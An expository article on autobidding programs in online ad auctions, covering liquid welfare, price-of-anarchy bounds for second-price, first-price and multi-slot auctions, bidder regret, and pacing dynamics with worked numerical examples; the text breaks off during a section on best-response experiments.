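# Price of Anarchy and Bidder Regret When Autobidders Learn Against Each Other

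## Autobidders, liquid welfare, the price of anarchy and regret

An autobidder is a program that bids in online advertising auctions on an advertiser's behalf. The advertiser sets a goal and some spending limits, and the program picks a bid for each auction, observes the result and adjusts. Rival bids now come mostly from other autobidders, so the market outcome depends on how these programs respond to one another. Researchers use two measures to judge that outcome. The *price of anarchy* compares the total value the market produces with the most it could have produced. *Regret* compares what a single bidder obtained with what it would have obtained by bidding better.

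### What the advertiser sets

*Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (Lucier, Pattathil and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical instruction to an autobidder: get as many clicks as possible, spend at most $1,000 a day, and pay at most $2 per click on average and never more than $10 for any one click. The advertiser does not choose bids for particular searches, web pages or people. Platforms sell each *impression* (one showing of an ad to one person) in a separate auction, and the autobidder must estimate the value of the impression before it bids, usually by predicting the chance of a click or a sale. Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids* describes a system that sets a new bid for every auction using signals such as the device, the location and the time of day.

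*Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by Google researchers, describes several autobidding services that advertisers can choose from. The oldest maximizes clicks within a daily budget. A newer one maximizes conversions, such as sales or sign-ups, while keeping their average cost below a target. A third accounts for some conversions being worth more than others and aims for a target return on the money spent. Platforms often run the autobidders themselves, but outside firms offer them too.

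Google reported, from internal data for 16 March to 12 April 2021, that more than 80% of its advertisers used automated bidding. Its product page, *Deliver better results with automated bidding*, still gives that figure without a date. *What's the most popular Google Ads bid strategy?* (2025), by the ad-management software vendor Adalysis, examined 16,825 Google search campaigns over three months of 2025. Among campaigns that recorded conversions and did not target the advertiser's own brand name, 9% used manual bidding. The true share may be slightly lower, because Google's system labels advertisers who bid through their own scripts as manual. The sample comes from one vendor and covers one platform, but both figures indicate that manual bidders are now a small minority.

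### Auctions, bidders and constraints

The highest bidder wins in both first-price and second-price auctions. The winner pays its own bid in a *first-price auction* and the second-highest bid in a *second-price auction*, so with bids of $5 and $3, it pays $5 under the first rule and $3 under the second. Both rules are in use. Aggarwal and colleagues note that Google moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions in 2019, while *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (2026) still treats the second-price rule as the widely adopted one.

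The textbook bidder is a *utility maximizer*, meaning it tries to maximize value minus payment. In a second-price auction, such a bidder can do no better than bid exactly what the item is worth to it, because its bid decides whether it wins but does not affect the price it pays. Economists call such auctions *truthful*. In a first-price auction, a bidder who bids its full value gains nothing by winning, so bidders bid less than their value. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2017) shows that when two bidders draw their values evenly at random between 0 and 1, each bids half its value.

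Most autobidding research instead assumes that bidders are *value maximizers*, which get as much value as possible within their spending limits and place no value on leftover money. Suppose an impression is worth $5 and costs $6. A utility maximizer declines it because buying would lose $1. A value maximizer that only has to break even overall, and has already bought $10 of value for $4, buys it and ends up with $15 of value for $10. Because a value maximizer will sometimes pay more for an impression than it is worth to that bidder, it may outbid someone who values the impression more.

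*Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) gives two reasons why this objective suits advertisers. They can check afterwards whether the program delivered the clicks within the limits, whereas checking a utility claim means inferring what would otherwise have happened. Many advertisers also cannot reliably put a dollar value on a click, which utility maximization requires.

Two limits recur throughout the literature. The *budget constraint* caps total payment at B, which allows an average payment of ρ = B/T per round over T rounds (one auction per round, say). The *return-on-investment (ROI) constraint*, often called a return-on-spend (RoS) constraint, requires total value to be at least r times total payment, where r is the advertiser's target. For example, if value is measured in clicks, a limit of $2 per click requires at least half a click per dollar, so r = 0.5. Both limits apply to totals,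 so the bidder may overpay in one auction and make up for it in another.

An autobidder's constraints apply across all its auctions, so it cannot choose its bid in one auction in isolation. In a truthful auction, though, it only has to choose one number, the fraction of its value to bid everywhere. The bidder cannot influence the price of an impression, so it should buy the impressions that cost least per dollar of value and stop when a constraint binds. Bidding a fixed fraction of value achieves this. For example, a bidder who always bids 0.6 times its value wins every impression that costs less than 60 cents per dollar of value, and no others. Aggarwal and colleagues prove the general version, in which the right number depends on how tightly each constraint binds.

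Papers write this number in two ways. One is the *bid multiplier* α:

bid = α × value

The other is the *pacing variable* μ:

bid = value / (1 + μ)

The multiplier α and μ are interchangeable, with α = 1/(1 + μ). Multipliers of 0.5 and 0.8 correspond to μ = 1 and μ = 0.25, and a larger μ means a lower bid. In a first-price auction, the winner's own bid sets the price, and the best bid is generally a more complicated function of value. Lucier and colleagues still use scaled bids. In their model, the program cannot observe an impression's value in advance, so it can only scale.

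### Liquid welfare

The usual measure of efficiency in an auction is welfare, the total value that the winners receive. It works badly when bidders have budgets. Suppose a platform has one ad slot to sell. A boutique would get $100 of value from the slot but has only $10 to spend. A bank would get $40 of value and has $50 to spend. Welfare is highest if the boutique wins, but the boutique cannot pay more than $10, and the bank will bid more than that under any ordinary auction rule. By this measure the auction loses 60% of the possible welfare, and the loss can be made arbitrarily large by raising the boutique's value while its budget stays at $10.

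*Liquid welfare* counts instead the most that each bidder would be willing and able to pay for what it receives. For a bidder with budget B and ROI target r who receives total value V, this is the smaller of B and V/r. Summing over bidders i gives

liquid welfare = Σ min(Bᵢ, Vᵢ/rᵢ)

With r = 1 for both bidders, the boutique's slot counts for min(10, 100) = 10 and the bank's for min(50, 40) = 40. The best outcome is now for the bank to win, and an auction can produce that outcome. If the bank required $2 of value per dollar spent (r = 2), its slot would count for min(50, 20) = 20. The formula also works when value is counted in clicks. For the advertiser with a $1,000 daily budget and a $2 limit, 300 clicks count for $600, and 800 clicks count for $1,000 because the budget caps them.

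Aggarwal and colleagues credit liquid welfare to a 2014 paper by Dobzinski and Leme. A drawback, as the boutique illustrates, is that a bidder with a small budget counts for little, however much an ad would help it. Lucier and colleagues concede that plain welfare would also be a reasonable goal where advertisers can express their aims in dollars, but they prefer liquid welfare, partly because strong impossibility results are an obstacle to any theory built on plain welfare.

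The platform's total revenue is at most total liquid welfare, and many of the proofs depend on this bound. A bidder who respects both limits pays at most B and at most V/r, so its payment is at most its contribution to liquid welfare. Revenue equals liquid welfare when every bidder has hit one of its limits.

### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is the best possible liquid welfare divided by the liquid welfare of the worst outcome under consideration. It is at least 1, and it equals 1 when even the worst outcome is optimal. A price of anarchy of 2 means that every outcome considered has at least half the best possible liquid welfare.

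Many papers invert the ratio and write a bound of 2 as 1/2. Roughgarden and colleagues, for example, show that a first-price auction of a single item achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible welfare when utility maximizers are in equilibrium. This is equivalent to a price of anarchy of at most about 1.58. *Non-uniform Bid-scaling and Equilibria for Different Auctions* (2023) uses the convention with numbers above 1 and gives 2 for first-price auctions among autobidders.

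A price of anarchy bound applies only to the outcomes under consideration. Most of the early results cover only equilibria, so their bounds don't apply to a market that never reaches one. A *pacing equilibrium* is a set of fixed multipliers, one per bidder, from which no bidder gains by changing its own multiplier within its constraints. When bidders have ROI constraints, some authors call it an autobidding equilibrium. Other results cover the *bidding dynamics*, the path of all bidders' multipliers over time, whether or not it settles.

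### Regret

A bidder's regret over T rounds is the value it would have collected with the *best fixed multiplier* minus the value it did collect. The best fixed multiplier is the one that, used in every round against the same rival bids, would have given the bidder the most value within its constraints.

As an example of the calculation, suppose a value maximizer bids in three second-price auctions with a total budget of $4 and no ROI target. Its bidding program starts with a multiplier of 0.2, loses, overcorrects to 0.7, wins an expensive impression, and then has too little money left.

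| Round | Value | Highest rival bid | Program's multiplier and bid | Program's result | Bid at fixed α = 0.5 | Result at fixed α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 | $1.00 | 0.2, $0.80 | loses | $2.00 | wins, pays $1.00 |
| 2 | $4 | $2.50 | 0.7, $2.80 | wins, pays $2.50 | $2.00 | loses |
| 3 | $5 | $2.00 | 0.3, $1.50 | loses | $2.50 | wins, pays $2.00 |
| Total value | | | | $4 | | $9 |

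With a fixed multiplier of 0.5, the bidder gets $9 of value for $3. At 0.7, it would win the first two rounds for $3.50, have 50 cents left for the third, and end with $8 of value. No fixed multiplier gets more than $9, so the program's regret is $9 − $4 = $5.

Over a long campaign, the rate at which regret grows with the number of rounds, T, matters most. Regret is *vanishing* if it grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If regret equals the square root of T, it is 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, and the average loss per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001. Regret is *linear* if it grows in proportion to T, so that the average loss per round does not shrink. A program that loses an average of 5 cents of value per round is 50,000 dollars behind after a million rounds. If rivals can behave in any way, no algorithm can guarantee vanishing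 regret relative to the best fixed multiplier, so researchers also use weaker benchmarks.

The definition has a weakness when the rivals are also learning, because it holds their bids fixed. If the program had bid 0.5 from the start, the rival programs would have seen different results and might have bid differently. Regret therefore measures the loss against the bids that actually occurred, and does not show what would have happened if the market were rerun.

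### Why the two measures can disagree

Because the price of anarchy concerns the whole market and regret concerns a single bidder, an efficient market can contain a bidder with very large regret. Suppose two advertisers each value every one of 100 impressions at $1, each has a budget of $100, and each must only break even. The first bids 60 cents every time and the second bids 50 cents. The first wins everything, and liquid welfare is 100, the highest possible, because the total is the same whichever advertiser wins. Yet the second advertiser could have bid 70 cents and won all 100 impressions for $60. It won nothing, so its regret is 100, and that regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

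Welfare can also be low when no bidder has regret. In a pacing equilibrium, regret is zero because no bidder can gain by switching to another multiplier. Lucier and colleagues note that in truthful auctions such an equilibrium may still deliver only about half of the optimal liquid welfare.

The classical link between regret and the price of anarchy holds only without long-term constraints. When every bidder has vanishing regret in an ordinary repeated auction, their average play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a distribution over joint bids from which no bidder gains by committing in advance to some other strategy. Roughgarden and colleagues show that welfare guarantees such as the 63% bound carry over to these equilibria. The argument fails when bidders have budgets. Lucier and colleagues, citing Gaitonde and others, state that low individual regret alone then does not guarantee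 any fixed share of the optimal liquid welfare.

### Best response and gradient steps

A program can respond to past results in two basic ways. The first is *best response*, in which it switches to the multiplier that would have been best against its rivals' latest bids. In the three-round example, any multiplier between 0.4 and 0.625 would be a best response, because it wins the first and third impressions and loses the second. Best response requires knowing what the rivals bid, and it can cause large jumps in the multiplier from one period to the next. In a pacing equilibrium, every bidder's multiplier is already a best response to the others'.

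The second way is to take *small gradient steps*. The program changes its multiplier slightly after each auction, in the direction that its own spending suggests. Aggarwal and colleagues describe a simple version for a bidder with only a budget, from a 2019 paper by Balseiro and Gur. The program bids value / (1 + μ), pays p (which is zero if it loses), and then updates

new μ = max(0, μ + η × (p − ρ))

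ρ is the per-round budget and η is a small step size, typically around 1/√T. (The survey prints the bracket with the opposite sign, which would raise bids after overspending and contradicts its description of the rule as self-correcting.) Suppose ρ is $1, η is 0.1 and μ is 0.25, so the program bids 80% of value. If it wins an auction and pays $3, it has spent $2 more than its per-round budget, so μ rises to 0.45 and the next bid falls to about 69% of value. If it loses that next auction, it has spent $1 less than its per-round budget, so μ falls to 0.35 and the bid rises to about 74%.

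The rule uses only the program's own payments, not rival bids, so it is practical on real platforms. Because each step is tiny, a single unusual auction does little harm, but a program that starts far from a good multiplier takes many rounds to reach it. When all the bidders follow such a rule at once, each bidder's steps change the prices the others are adjusting to.

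## What equilibrium guarantees, from 2019 on

Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019), in *Autobidding with Constraints*, proved that when autobidders in a second-price market reach an equilibrium, where none can do better by changing its multiplier, the market achieves at least half of the best possible liquid welfare. Its price of anarchy is therefore at most 2. The benchmark is the best allocation a central planner could choose knowing every value and ignoring prices and incentives. The theorem covers value maximizers with any number of spending limits, including budgets and ROI targets. Most later work on autobidding tries to extend the bound of 2, match it in other auctions or improve on it.

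### Why the loss is at most half

The proof is easiest to follow when each bidder has only an ROI constraint with target 1. Each bidder's total payment then cannot exceed the total value of the items it wins, and liquid welfare equals total value. An item's *rightful winner* is the bidder who values it most.

1. No bidder bids less than its value. Bidding lower could only lose it items that cost no more than they are worth, and those never hurt a break-even constraint.
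2. If an item goes to its rightful winner, its full value counts towards welfare.
3. If it goes to someone else, that winner pays at least the rightful winner's bid, which by step 1 is at least the rightful winner's value.
4. The best possible value of each item therefore appears either in the total value or in the total payments, so value plus payments is at least the optimum.
5. Every bidder breaks even, so total payments are at most total value. Twice the total value is therefore at least the optimum.

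Step 1 is partly an assumption. Suppose bidder 1 values an item at 1 cent and bids $2, while bidder 2 values it at $1 and bids nothing. Bidder 1 wins for free, and bidder 2 cannot win without paying $2 for $1 of value. Neither can do better by changing their own bid, yet the item goes to someone who values it at 1 cent instead of $1. Researchers exclude such cases because bidding nothing is a *dominated* strategy, meaning that a bid of $1 never does worse for bidder 2 and sometimes does better.

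Budgets complicate step 1 because a bidder short of money has to bid below its value. When bidders have both a budget and an ROI target, the 2019 argument has three cases. A bidder that has spent its whole budget B already contributes B to liquid welfare, the most it could contribute under any allocation. A bidder constrained by neither limit already wins everything it wants. A bidder constrained only by its ROI target r bids at least value / r, so the five steps apply to it with value / r in place of value.

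### A market that loses almost half

A market with two items and two bidders, both with an ROI target of 1, shows that the bound cannot be improved for second-price auctions.

| | Value of A | Value of B | Multiplier | Bid on A | Bid on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | $1 | $0.01 | 150 | $150 | $1.50 |
| Bidder 2 | $0 | $1 | 1 | $0 | $1 |

Bidder 1 wins A for free, because nobody else wants it, and spends the resulting $1 of surplus on B. It gets $1.01 of value for $1, which meets its target. Bidder 2 gets nothing and would have to pay $1.50 to win B. The total value is $1.01, but it would have been $2 if each bidder had won the item it values most. As bidder 1's value for B shrinks towards zero, the ratio of the best possible total to the actual total approaches 2.

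The same two bidders can also reach an efficient outcome. If bidder 2 bids $1.50 for B and bidder 1 bids 50 cents, bidder 2 wins B for 50 cents, and bidder 1 cannot afford to outbid bidder 2.

### When an equilibrium exists

Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) proved that an equilibrium exists if no single impression carries noticeable weight. Each bidder's spending then changes smoothly with the multipliers, so a standard fixed-point theorem applies. With a finite list of impressions, raising a multiplier slightly can win a whole extra impression, which makes spending jump. Li and Tang (2022), in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, argue that the earlier treatment is incomplete because of these jumps and because it does not ensure that tied impressions are fully allocated.

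The example again has two bidders who must break even. Item 1 is worth $1 to bidder 1 and nothing to bidder 2. Item 2 is worth $1 to bidder 1 and $3 to bidder 2. Bidder 1 gets item 1 for free and wants to spend its surplus on item 2, where bidder 2 bids $3. It cannot afford the whole item, since it would pay $3 for $2 of total value, but it can afford half, which brings both its total value and its total payment to $1.50. If the auctions repeat, bidder 1's bid hovers around $3 and wins item 2 half the time. This state is stable on average, but no fixed tie-breaking rule turns it into an ordinary equilibrium, because if both bids are exactly $3, bidder 2 gains by bidding a cent more and taking the whole item.

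Li and Tang therefore make the division of tied items part of the equilibrium. Their *autobidding equilibrium* consists of a multiplier for each bidder and a share of each item for each of its highest bidders. Every item is fully allocated at the second-highest bid, every bidder meets its ROI target, and any bidder with surplus left has raised its multiplier to a fixed cap. They prove that such an equilibrium always exists by replacing the auction with a smoothed version, in which bidders close to the top share the item, and then shrinking the smoothing to zero. According to the survey by Aggarwal and colleagues, Conitzer and others had already done the same for bidders with budgets.

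Li and Tang also go too far in saying that their example has no pure Nash equilibrium (an equilibrium in fixed bids) under any tie-breaking rule. If bidder 2 bids $5 for item 2 and bidder 1 bids $2, bidder 2 wins the item for $2. Neither can then gain by changing its multiplier, at least if ties are split evenly or always go to the same bidder. Their definition of equilibrium excludes this outcome because both bidders have surplus left and neither is at the cap. It excludes the efficient outcome in the earlier market for the same reason, so papers on "equilibrium" do not all consider the same set of outcomes. The bound of 2 holds under either definition.

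A market can also have several equilibria with very different outcomes for the same bidder. Suppose bidder 1 values two items at $2 and $1, and bidder 2 values them at $1 and $2. If both use a multiplier of 2, each wins its favourite item for $2, and the total value is $4. If bidder 1 uses 3 and bidder 2 uses 1, bidder 1 wins both items for $3, and the total value is $3. Bidder 2 then gets nothing, although the market is symmetric. In simulated markets, Li and Tang often found advertisers who won nothing in one equilibrium and a substantial amount in another. Finding any equilibrium is computationally hard in general, and so is finding one that is noticeably better than the worst.

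### First-price auctions

In a first-price auction, a bidder that uses one multiplier α for all its bids pays α times the value of everything it wins. If it only has to break even, it can set α = 1. When every bidder does so, each item goes to the bidder that values it most, and the price of anarchy is 1. But a bidder that can set each bid separately can do better by bidding low where it has little competition and high elsewhere.

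Liaw, Mehta and Perlroth (2022), in *Efficiency of non-truthful auctions under auto-bidding*, showed that this freedom brings the price of anarchy back to exactly 2. Deng, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World*, proved the same when bidders may also randomize their bids. In their bad example, bidder 1 values only item A, at $1, and bidder 2 values only item B, at slightly less than $1. Bidder 1 wins A on a tie with a bid of zero and wins B with a bid of $1, so it breaks even. Bidder 2 cannot win B without paying more than B is worth to it, so the auction produces $1 of value when almost $2 was possible.

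The proof of the upper bound compares each bidder's equilibrium outcome with what it would get by bidding exactly its value on every item, and it does not need to rule out low bids. Bidding this way always breaks even in a first-price auction, so a value maximizer in equilibrium must already be getting at least as much value. For each item, the rightful winner bidding this way would either win or face a higher rival bid, in which case the actual winner is paying more than the rightful winner's value. The rest of the argument is the same as for a second-price auction.

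The result changes when some of the bidders are utility maximizers. The paper compares the possible cases, given here as prices of anarchy:

| Bidders | Second-price | First-price |
|---|---|---|
| Value maximizers only | 2 | 2 |
| Both kinds | 2 | about 2.19 |
| Utility maximizers only | 1 | about 1.16 |

The 1.16 comes from Jin and Lu (2022) and replaces the older bound of 1.58. The 2.19 is exact, and a market with two bidders and two items attains it. Bidder 1 is a utility maximizer who values item A at $1. Bidder 2 is an autobidder who values only item B, at about 55 cents. Bidder 2 wins B for free and spends its 55 cents of surplus on random bids for A, which is worth nothing to it. It randomizes so that bidder 1 expects about 16 cents of profit from any bid up to 84 cents, including zero. Bidding zero is then a best response for bidder 1, who wins A only about 16% of the time. Total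 value averages about 71 cents out of a possible $1.55. The outcome is worse than when every bidder is an autobidder, because a utility maximizer holds its bids down to protect its profit, which lets a rival take the item at a low price.

Budgets make a single multiplier much less attractive. Suppose an advertiser with $10 to spend values two identical impressions at $10 each, and a rival bids $6 on both. With one multiplier the advertiser bids the same on both, so it wins both for at least $12 or wins neither, although it could afford one. Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis (2026) note in *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* that the price of anarchy for value maximizers with budgets is unbounded when they must use a single multiplier. For utility maximizers with budgets, they prove a bound of about 2.19, which holds even for coarse correlated equilibria. According to the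 survey, when bidders may set each bid separately, the first-price bound for value maximizers with both kinds of limit is 2, provided that no impression is worth more to a bidder than its whole budget.

### Auctions with several slots

Search engines usually sell several ad slots on a page, and the higher slots get more clicks. In a *generalized second-price auction*, the standard format for search ads, bidders take the slots in order of their bids and each pays the next-highest bid per click. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficiency of the Generalized Second-Price Auction for Value Maximizers* that this auction's price of anarchy is unbounded when value maximizers can bid freely.

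Suppose the top slot gets 100 clicks and the second slot gets one. Bidder 1 values a click at 1 cent and bids $5. Bidder 2 values a click at $1 and bids 1 cent. Bidder 1 takes the top slot, pays 1 cent a click and breaks even. Bidder 2 gets one click for free, and would have to pay $5 a click to move up. The total value is $2, against just over $100 if they swapped places. Bidder 2's low bid would be dominated in a single-slot auction, but it isn't with two slots, because taking a lower slot cheaply sometimes leaves a bidder with more surplus to spend in other auctions.

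According to the paper, the worst case is unlikely in practice because it requires the second slot to be almost worthless compared with the first. The paper's detailed bound improves as click rates fall more gradually from slot to slot. The loss also depends on bidders being able to bid freely. If each bidder uses one multiplier of at least 1, bidder 2 cannot bid below $1 a click, and the bound returns to 2. The same bound holds for the *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction*, the truthful version for several slots, in which each bidder pays for the loss it causes the others.

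In *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (February 2026), Dütting, Li and colleagues extended these results to shopping ads, where a retailer can win several slots on one page for different products. They proved that an autobidding equilibrium always exists under both payment rules, and that the price of anarchy is exactly 2. Each bidder again uses one multiplier.

The step about prices is harder here, because a displaced product protects welfare only if it sets the price the winner pays. Under the paper's generalized second-price rule, a retailer's own products do not set its prices. But a retailer with one multiplier ranks its own products in order of value, so it never displaces a better product of its own. The paper uses this to show that a displaced product always belongs to a different bidder from the product that displaced it, which makes payments high enough for value plus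 payments to reach the optimum.

The tight example resembles the one with two items. There are ten equally good slots. Retailer 1 has one product worth $10 and nine worth almost nothing, and retailer 2 has ten products worth $1 each. Retailer 1 can win all ten slots for $10, so the total value is about $10 instead of the best possible $19. If the number of slots grows and the first product is always worth as many dollars as there are slots, the ratio of the best possible value to the actual value approaches 2.

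### Randomized auctions

Liaw and colleagues proved that no deterministic auction has a price of anarchy below 2, even with two bidders, if the highest bidder wins and the price rises with the bids without limit. Their construction gives one bidder enough surplus from an uncontested item to outbid its rival on another under any such pricing rule.

Randomizing the winner lowers the price of anarchy a little. In 2022, Mehta proposed an auction in which the highest bidder wins outright only if its bid exceeds the next one by a set factor. Otherwise, a lottery between the top two decides, so an overbidding rival that is only narrowly ahead is no longer certain to win. With two bidders and truthful pricing, the price of anarchy falls to about 1.89. Liaw and colleagues combined a similar lottery with first-price payments and reached 1.8. That lottery with truthful pricing gave 1.98, or about 1.9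 with the best threshold, so part of the gain comes from the payment rule.

These gains apply to two bidders. Liaw and colleagues also proved that as the number of bidders grows, the price of anarchy of essentially any auction, randomized or not, approaches at least 2. The 2024 survey lists as unsolved whether some randomized auction stays strictly below 2 for every fixed number of bidders. In February 2026, *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues) still described beating 2 with randomization in general settings as open.

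### Reserve prices based on value estimates

A platform that can estimate the bidders' values has a stronger tool. It can set each bidder a *reserve price*, the least that bidder must pay to win. Suppose that in the market with items A and B the platform sets reserves equal to its estimates, which are 80% of the true values. Bidder 1 must then pay 80 cents for A, which leaves it 20 cents of surplus, too little to take B from bidder 2 for $1. A smaller loss is still possible. If B were worth only 20 cents to bidder 2, bidder 1 could take it, and the total value would be about $1 out of a possible $1.20.

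The general results assume that each estimate is between γ times the true value and the true value itself, for some γ between 0 and 1. For VCG auctions with reserves based on these estimates, the survey reports a price of anarchy bound of 2 − γ, which is 1.2 in the example, where γ is 0.8. The platform can also add a *boost* to each bid before ranking the bidders, in proportion to the bidder's estimated value. With both reserves and boosts, the bound is 2/(1 + γ), or about 1.11 when γ is 0.8. If the platform knows the values exactly, boosts alone can bring the price of anarchy arbitrarily close to 1, because large enough boosts make the ranking depend almost entirely on value.

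Reserves also lower the price of anarchy bound in first-price auctions with both kinds of bidders. The formula in the first-price paper by Deng and colleagues gives a bound of about 1.54 when γ is 0.5, compared with 2.19 without estimates, and 1 when the estimates are exact.

All of this depends on the platform having the estimates. Liaw and colleagues point out that the autobidder is often a separate system or belongs to another company, in which case the auction receives only bids.

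### The assumption of equilibrium

As long as bidders obey their constraints, total payments are at most liquid welfare, whether or not the market is in equilibrium. The proofs of these bounds also require that no bidder passes up value it could buy within its constraints, which may not hold while the market is still adjusting.

Suppose a cautious program starts by bidding 5 cents for an item worth $1 to its advertiser. A rival who values the item at 6 cents bids 6 cents and wins it for 5. Both bidders are within their limits, but the auction yields 6 cents of value out of a possible $1. The cautious program may well raise its bid after a few losses. Until it does, the bound of 2 does not apply, and the theorems proving that an equilibrium exists do not show that programs adjusting to one another will ever reach one.

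## Repeated response and the difficulty of reaching equilibrium, 2007 to 2021

Researchers were studying how bids change over time long before they proved the equilibrium bounds. By 2007, observers had seen bids in search auctions cycle. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007), in *Dynamics of bid optimization in online advertisement auctions*, asked whether bids set by a common bidding rule would ever settle.

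Most of this early work concerns utility maximizers with budgets, who never bid more than an item is worth to them. For them, a pacing equilibrium is a set of multipliers between 0 and 1 at which no bidder overspends and any bidder that bids below full value spends its whole budget. *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets* (Conitzer, Kroer and colleagues, 2019) contains the existence proof mentioned earlier.

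### Daily adjustments and random noise

Borgs and colleagues studied a rule in which an advertiser scales all its values by one multiplier and updates that multiplier once a day. If the budget runs out before the day ends, the multiplier falls by a small fixed percentage. Otherwise it rises by about the same percentage, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose two advertisers compete in first-price auctions for 1,000 impressions a day. Each values an impression at $1, has $500 a day to spend, and adjusts its bid by 1% each day. Today advertiser A bids 50.5 cents and advertiser B bids 50 cents. A wins about 990 impressions, runs out of money and lowers its bid to 50 cents for tomorrow. B has money left and raises its bid to 50.5 cents. They swap roles every day, so neither bid climbs towards $1, and the platform collects only about $505 a day from a combined budget of $1,000.

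Borgs and colleagues proposed that, in each auction, the platform shrink each bid by its own small random percentage before picking the winner, who still pays its original bid. An advertiser that bids slightly less than its rival then wins some of the time. A and B split the impressions almost equally, neither runs out of budget, and both raise their bids until they are close to $1. The platform's revenue roughly doubles.

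Borgs and colleagues proved that, in first-price auctions with this noise, the rule always settles to within any chosen tolerance if the daily steps are small enough. With a tolerance of 5%, for example, from some day on no advertiser runs out of money before the last 5% of the day, and every advertiser either spends at least 95% of its budget or bids at least 95% of its value. As the tolerance and the noise shrink, the prices approach those of the unique *market equilibrium*, at which the impressions that advertisers want to buy with their budgets match the supply.

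The key step of the proof concerns the advertiser that runs out of money earliest. If it ran out early yesterday, it bids 1% less today, and no rival has cut its bid by more than that. It therefore wins impressions no faster and pays 1% less for each, so its money lasts longer. This reasoning fails in a second-price auction because a rival's bid sets the price. If the rival raises its bid, the advertiser may spend faster even though it has lowered its own.

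Borgs and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that noise would also make bidding in second-price auctions settle, and their simulations supported this. Across 150 random markets, noise usually increased both revenue and efficiency, but only by 1.5% to 5% on average.

### Small steps after every auction

Balseiro and Gur (2019), in *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets*, studied bidders in second-price auctions who adjust after every auction instead of every day, using the small gradient steps described earlier. They proved that the bidders' multipliers converge when all of them adjust this way. They also identified large markets in which a bidder gains almost nothing by switching to another strategy, even one that uses complete information about the other bidders.

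The convergence proof needs strong assumptions. One is that the bidders' values are independent of one another. Another is that payments are *strongly monotone* in the pacing variables. Let Gᵢ(μ) be bidder i's expected payment when the bidders' pacing variables are μ. There must be a constant λ > 0 such that, for any two sets of pacing variables μ and μ′,

Σ (μᵢ − μ′ᵢ) × (Gᵢ(μ′) − Gᵢ(μ)) ≥ λ × Σ (μᵢ − μ′ᵢ)²

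A larger μ means a lower bid, so a bidder adds a positive amount to the left side if it pays less when it bids less. The condition allows some bidders to pay more when they bid less, but the positive amounts from other bidders must outweigh the negative amounts in every comparison.

A market with two bidders can violate the condition. Each day the platform sells item A, worth $4 to bidder 1 and $1 to bidder 2, and item B, worth $1 to bidder 1 and $4 to bidder 2. If both multipliers are above 0.25, each bidder wins the item it values more and pays the other bidder's multiplier in dollars. If bidder 1 uses 0.8 and bidder 2 uses 0.5, bidder 1 pays 50 cents and bidder 2 pays 80 cents. Swapping the multipliers swaps the payments. In both cases the bidder with the higher multiplier pays less, and the left side of the condition is −0.45.

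Small steps then lead away from equilibrium. Suppose each bidder has a budget of 60 cents a day. If both use a multiplier of 0.6, they are in equilibrium, because each spends exactly its budget. If bidder 2's multiplier rises slightly to 0.62, bidder 1 pays 62 cents, which is over its budget, so it lowers its multiplier. That makes item B cheaper for bidder 2, which now has money to spare and raises its own multiplier, so bidder 1 overspends by even more.

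The two bidders' values in this market are also far from independent, since an item that one wants badly is worth little to the other. Chen, Kroer and Kumar (2021), in *The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions*, consider both assumptions unlikely to hold in practice. Independence is a poor assumption for advertising because a user about to buy a car is valuable to every car maker.

Conitzer and colleagues give a general reason why second-price markets are hard to predict. When one bidder lowers its multiplier, a rival may win more items and have to lower its own multiplier to stay within budget. But if the first bidder had been setting the rival's prices, the rival now pays less and can raise its multiplier. Which effect is larger depends on the market.

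### Iterated best response

In *iterated best response*, bidders jump straight to the best multiplier instead of taking small steps:

1. Every bidder starts with some multiplier.
2. One bidder looks at its rivals' current bids and works out which multiplier would give it the most utility within its budget.
3. It switches to that multiplier, and the next bidder does the same against the updated bids.
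4. The process continues until no bidder wants to change, which means that the market has reached an equilibrium.

In some versions, all the bidders switch at the same time. Either way, the process may never stop. Conitzer and colleagues constructed a second-price market with three bidders and six items in which it cycles forever. The table gives, in dollars, each bidder's budget and its value for each item.

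| | Budget | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 60 | 100 | 1,300 | 123 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Bidder 2 | 1,300 | 0 | 6,503 | 300.60 | 501 | 0 | 25 |
| Bidder 3 | unlimited | 50 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 10 | 5 |

Everyone starts with a multiplier of 1. Bidder 1 wins items 1 and 5 and spends exactly $60. Bidder 2 wins the other four for $1,928, well over its budget.

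- Bidder 2 cuts its multiplier to just under 0.2, which leaves it with item 2 alone for $1,300.
- Bidder 2's bid for item 3 is now only about $60.10, so bidder 1 wins that item too, and its price alone exceeds bidder 1's budget. Bidder 1 cuts its multiplier to about 0.49, where it ties for item 3 and loses everything else.
- Bidder 1's lower bid for item 2 reduces the price bidder 2 pays from $1,300 to about $635. Bidder 2 can now afford all four of its items for about $1,200, so it goes back to 1.
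- Bidder 1 loses item 3 and has its $60 free again. It goes back to 1, and the market is where it started.

This market does have an equilibrium, but best response from this starting point never finds it.

### How best response did in experiments

Conitzer and colleagues also ran best response on 50 small markets, chosen at random from a larger set that included artificial markets and simplified versions of real ones. Bidders began with random multipliers, and at the end of each simulated day, every bidder switched to its best response to that day's bids. In one version, a bidder with several equally good multipliers chose the highest, and in the other it chose the lowest.

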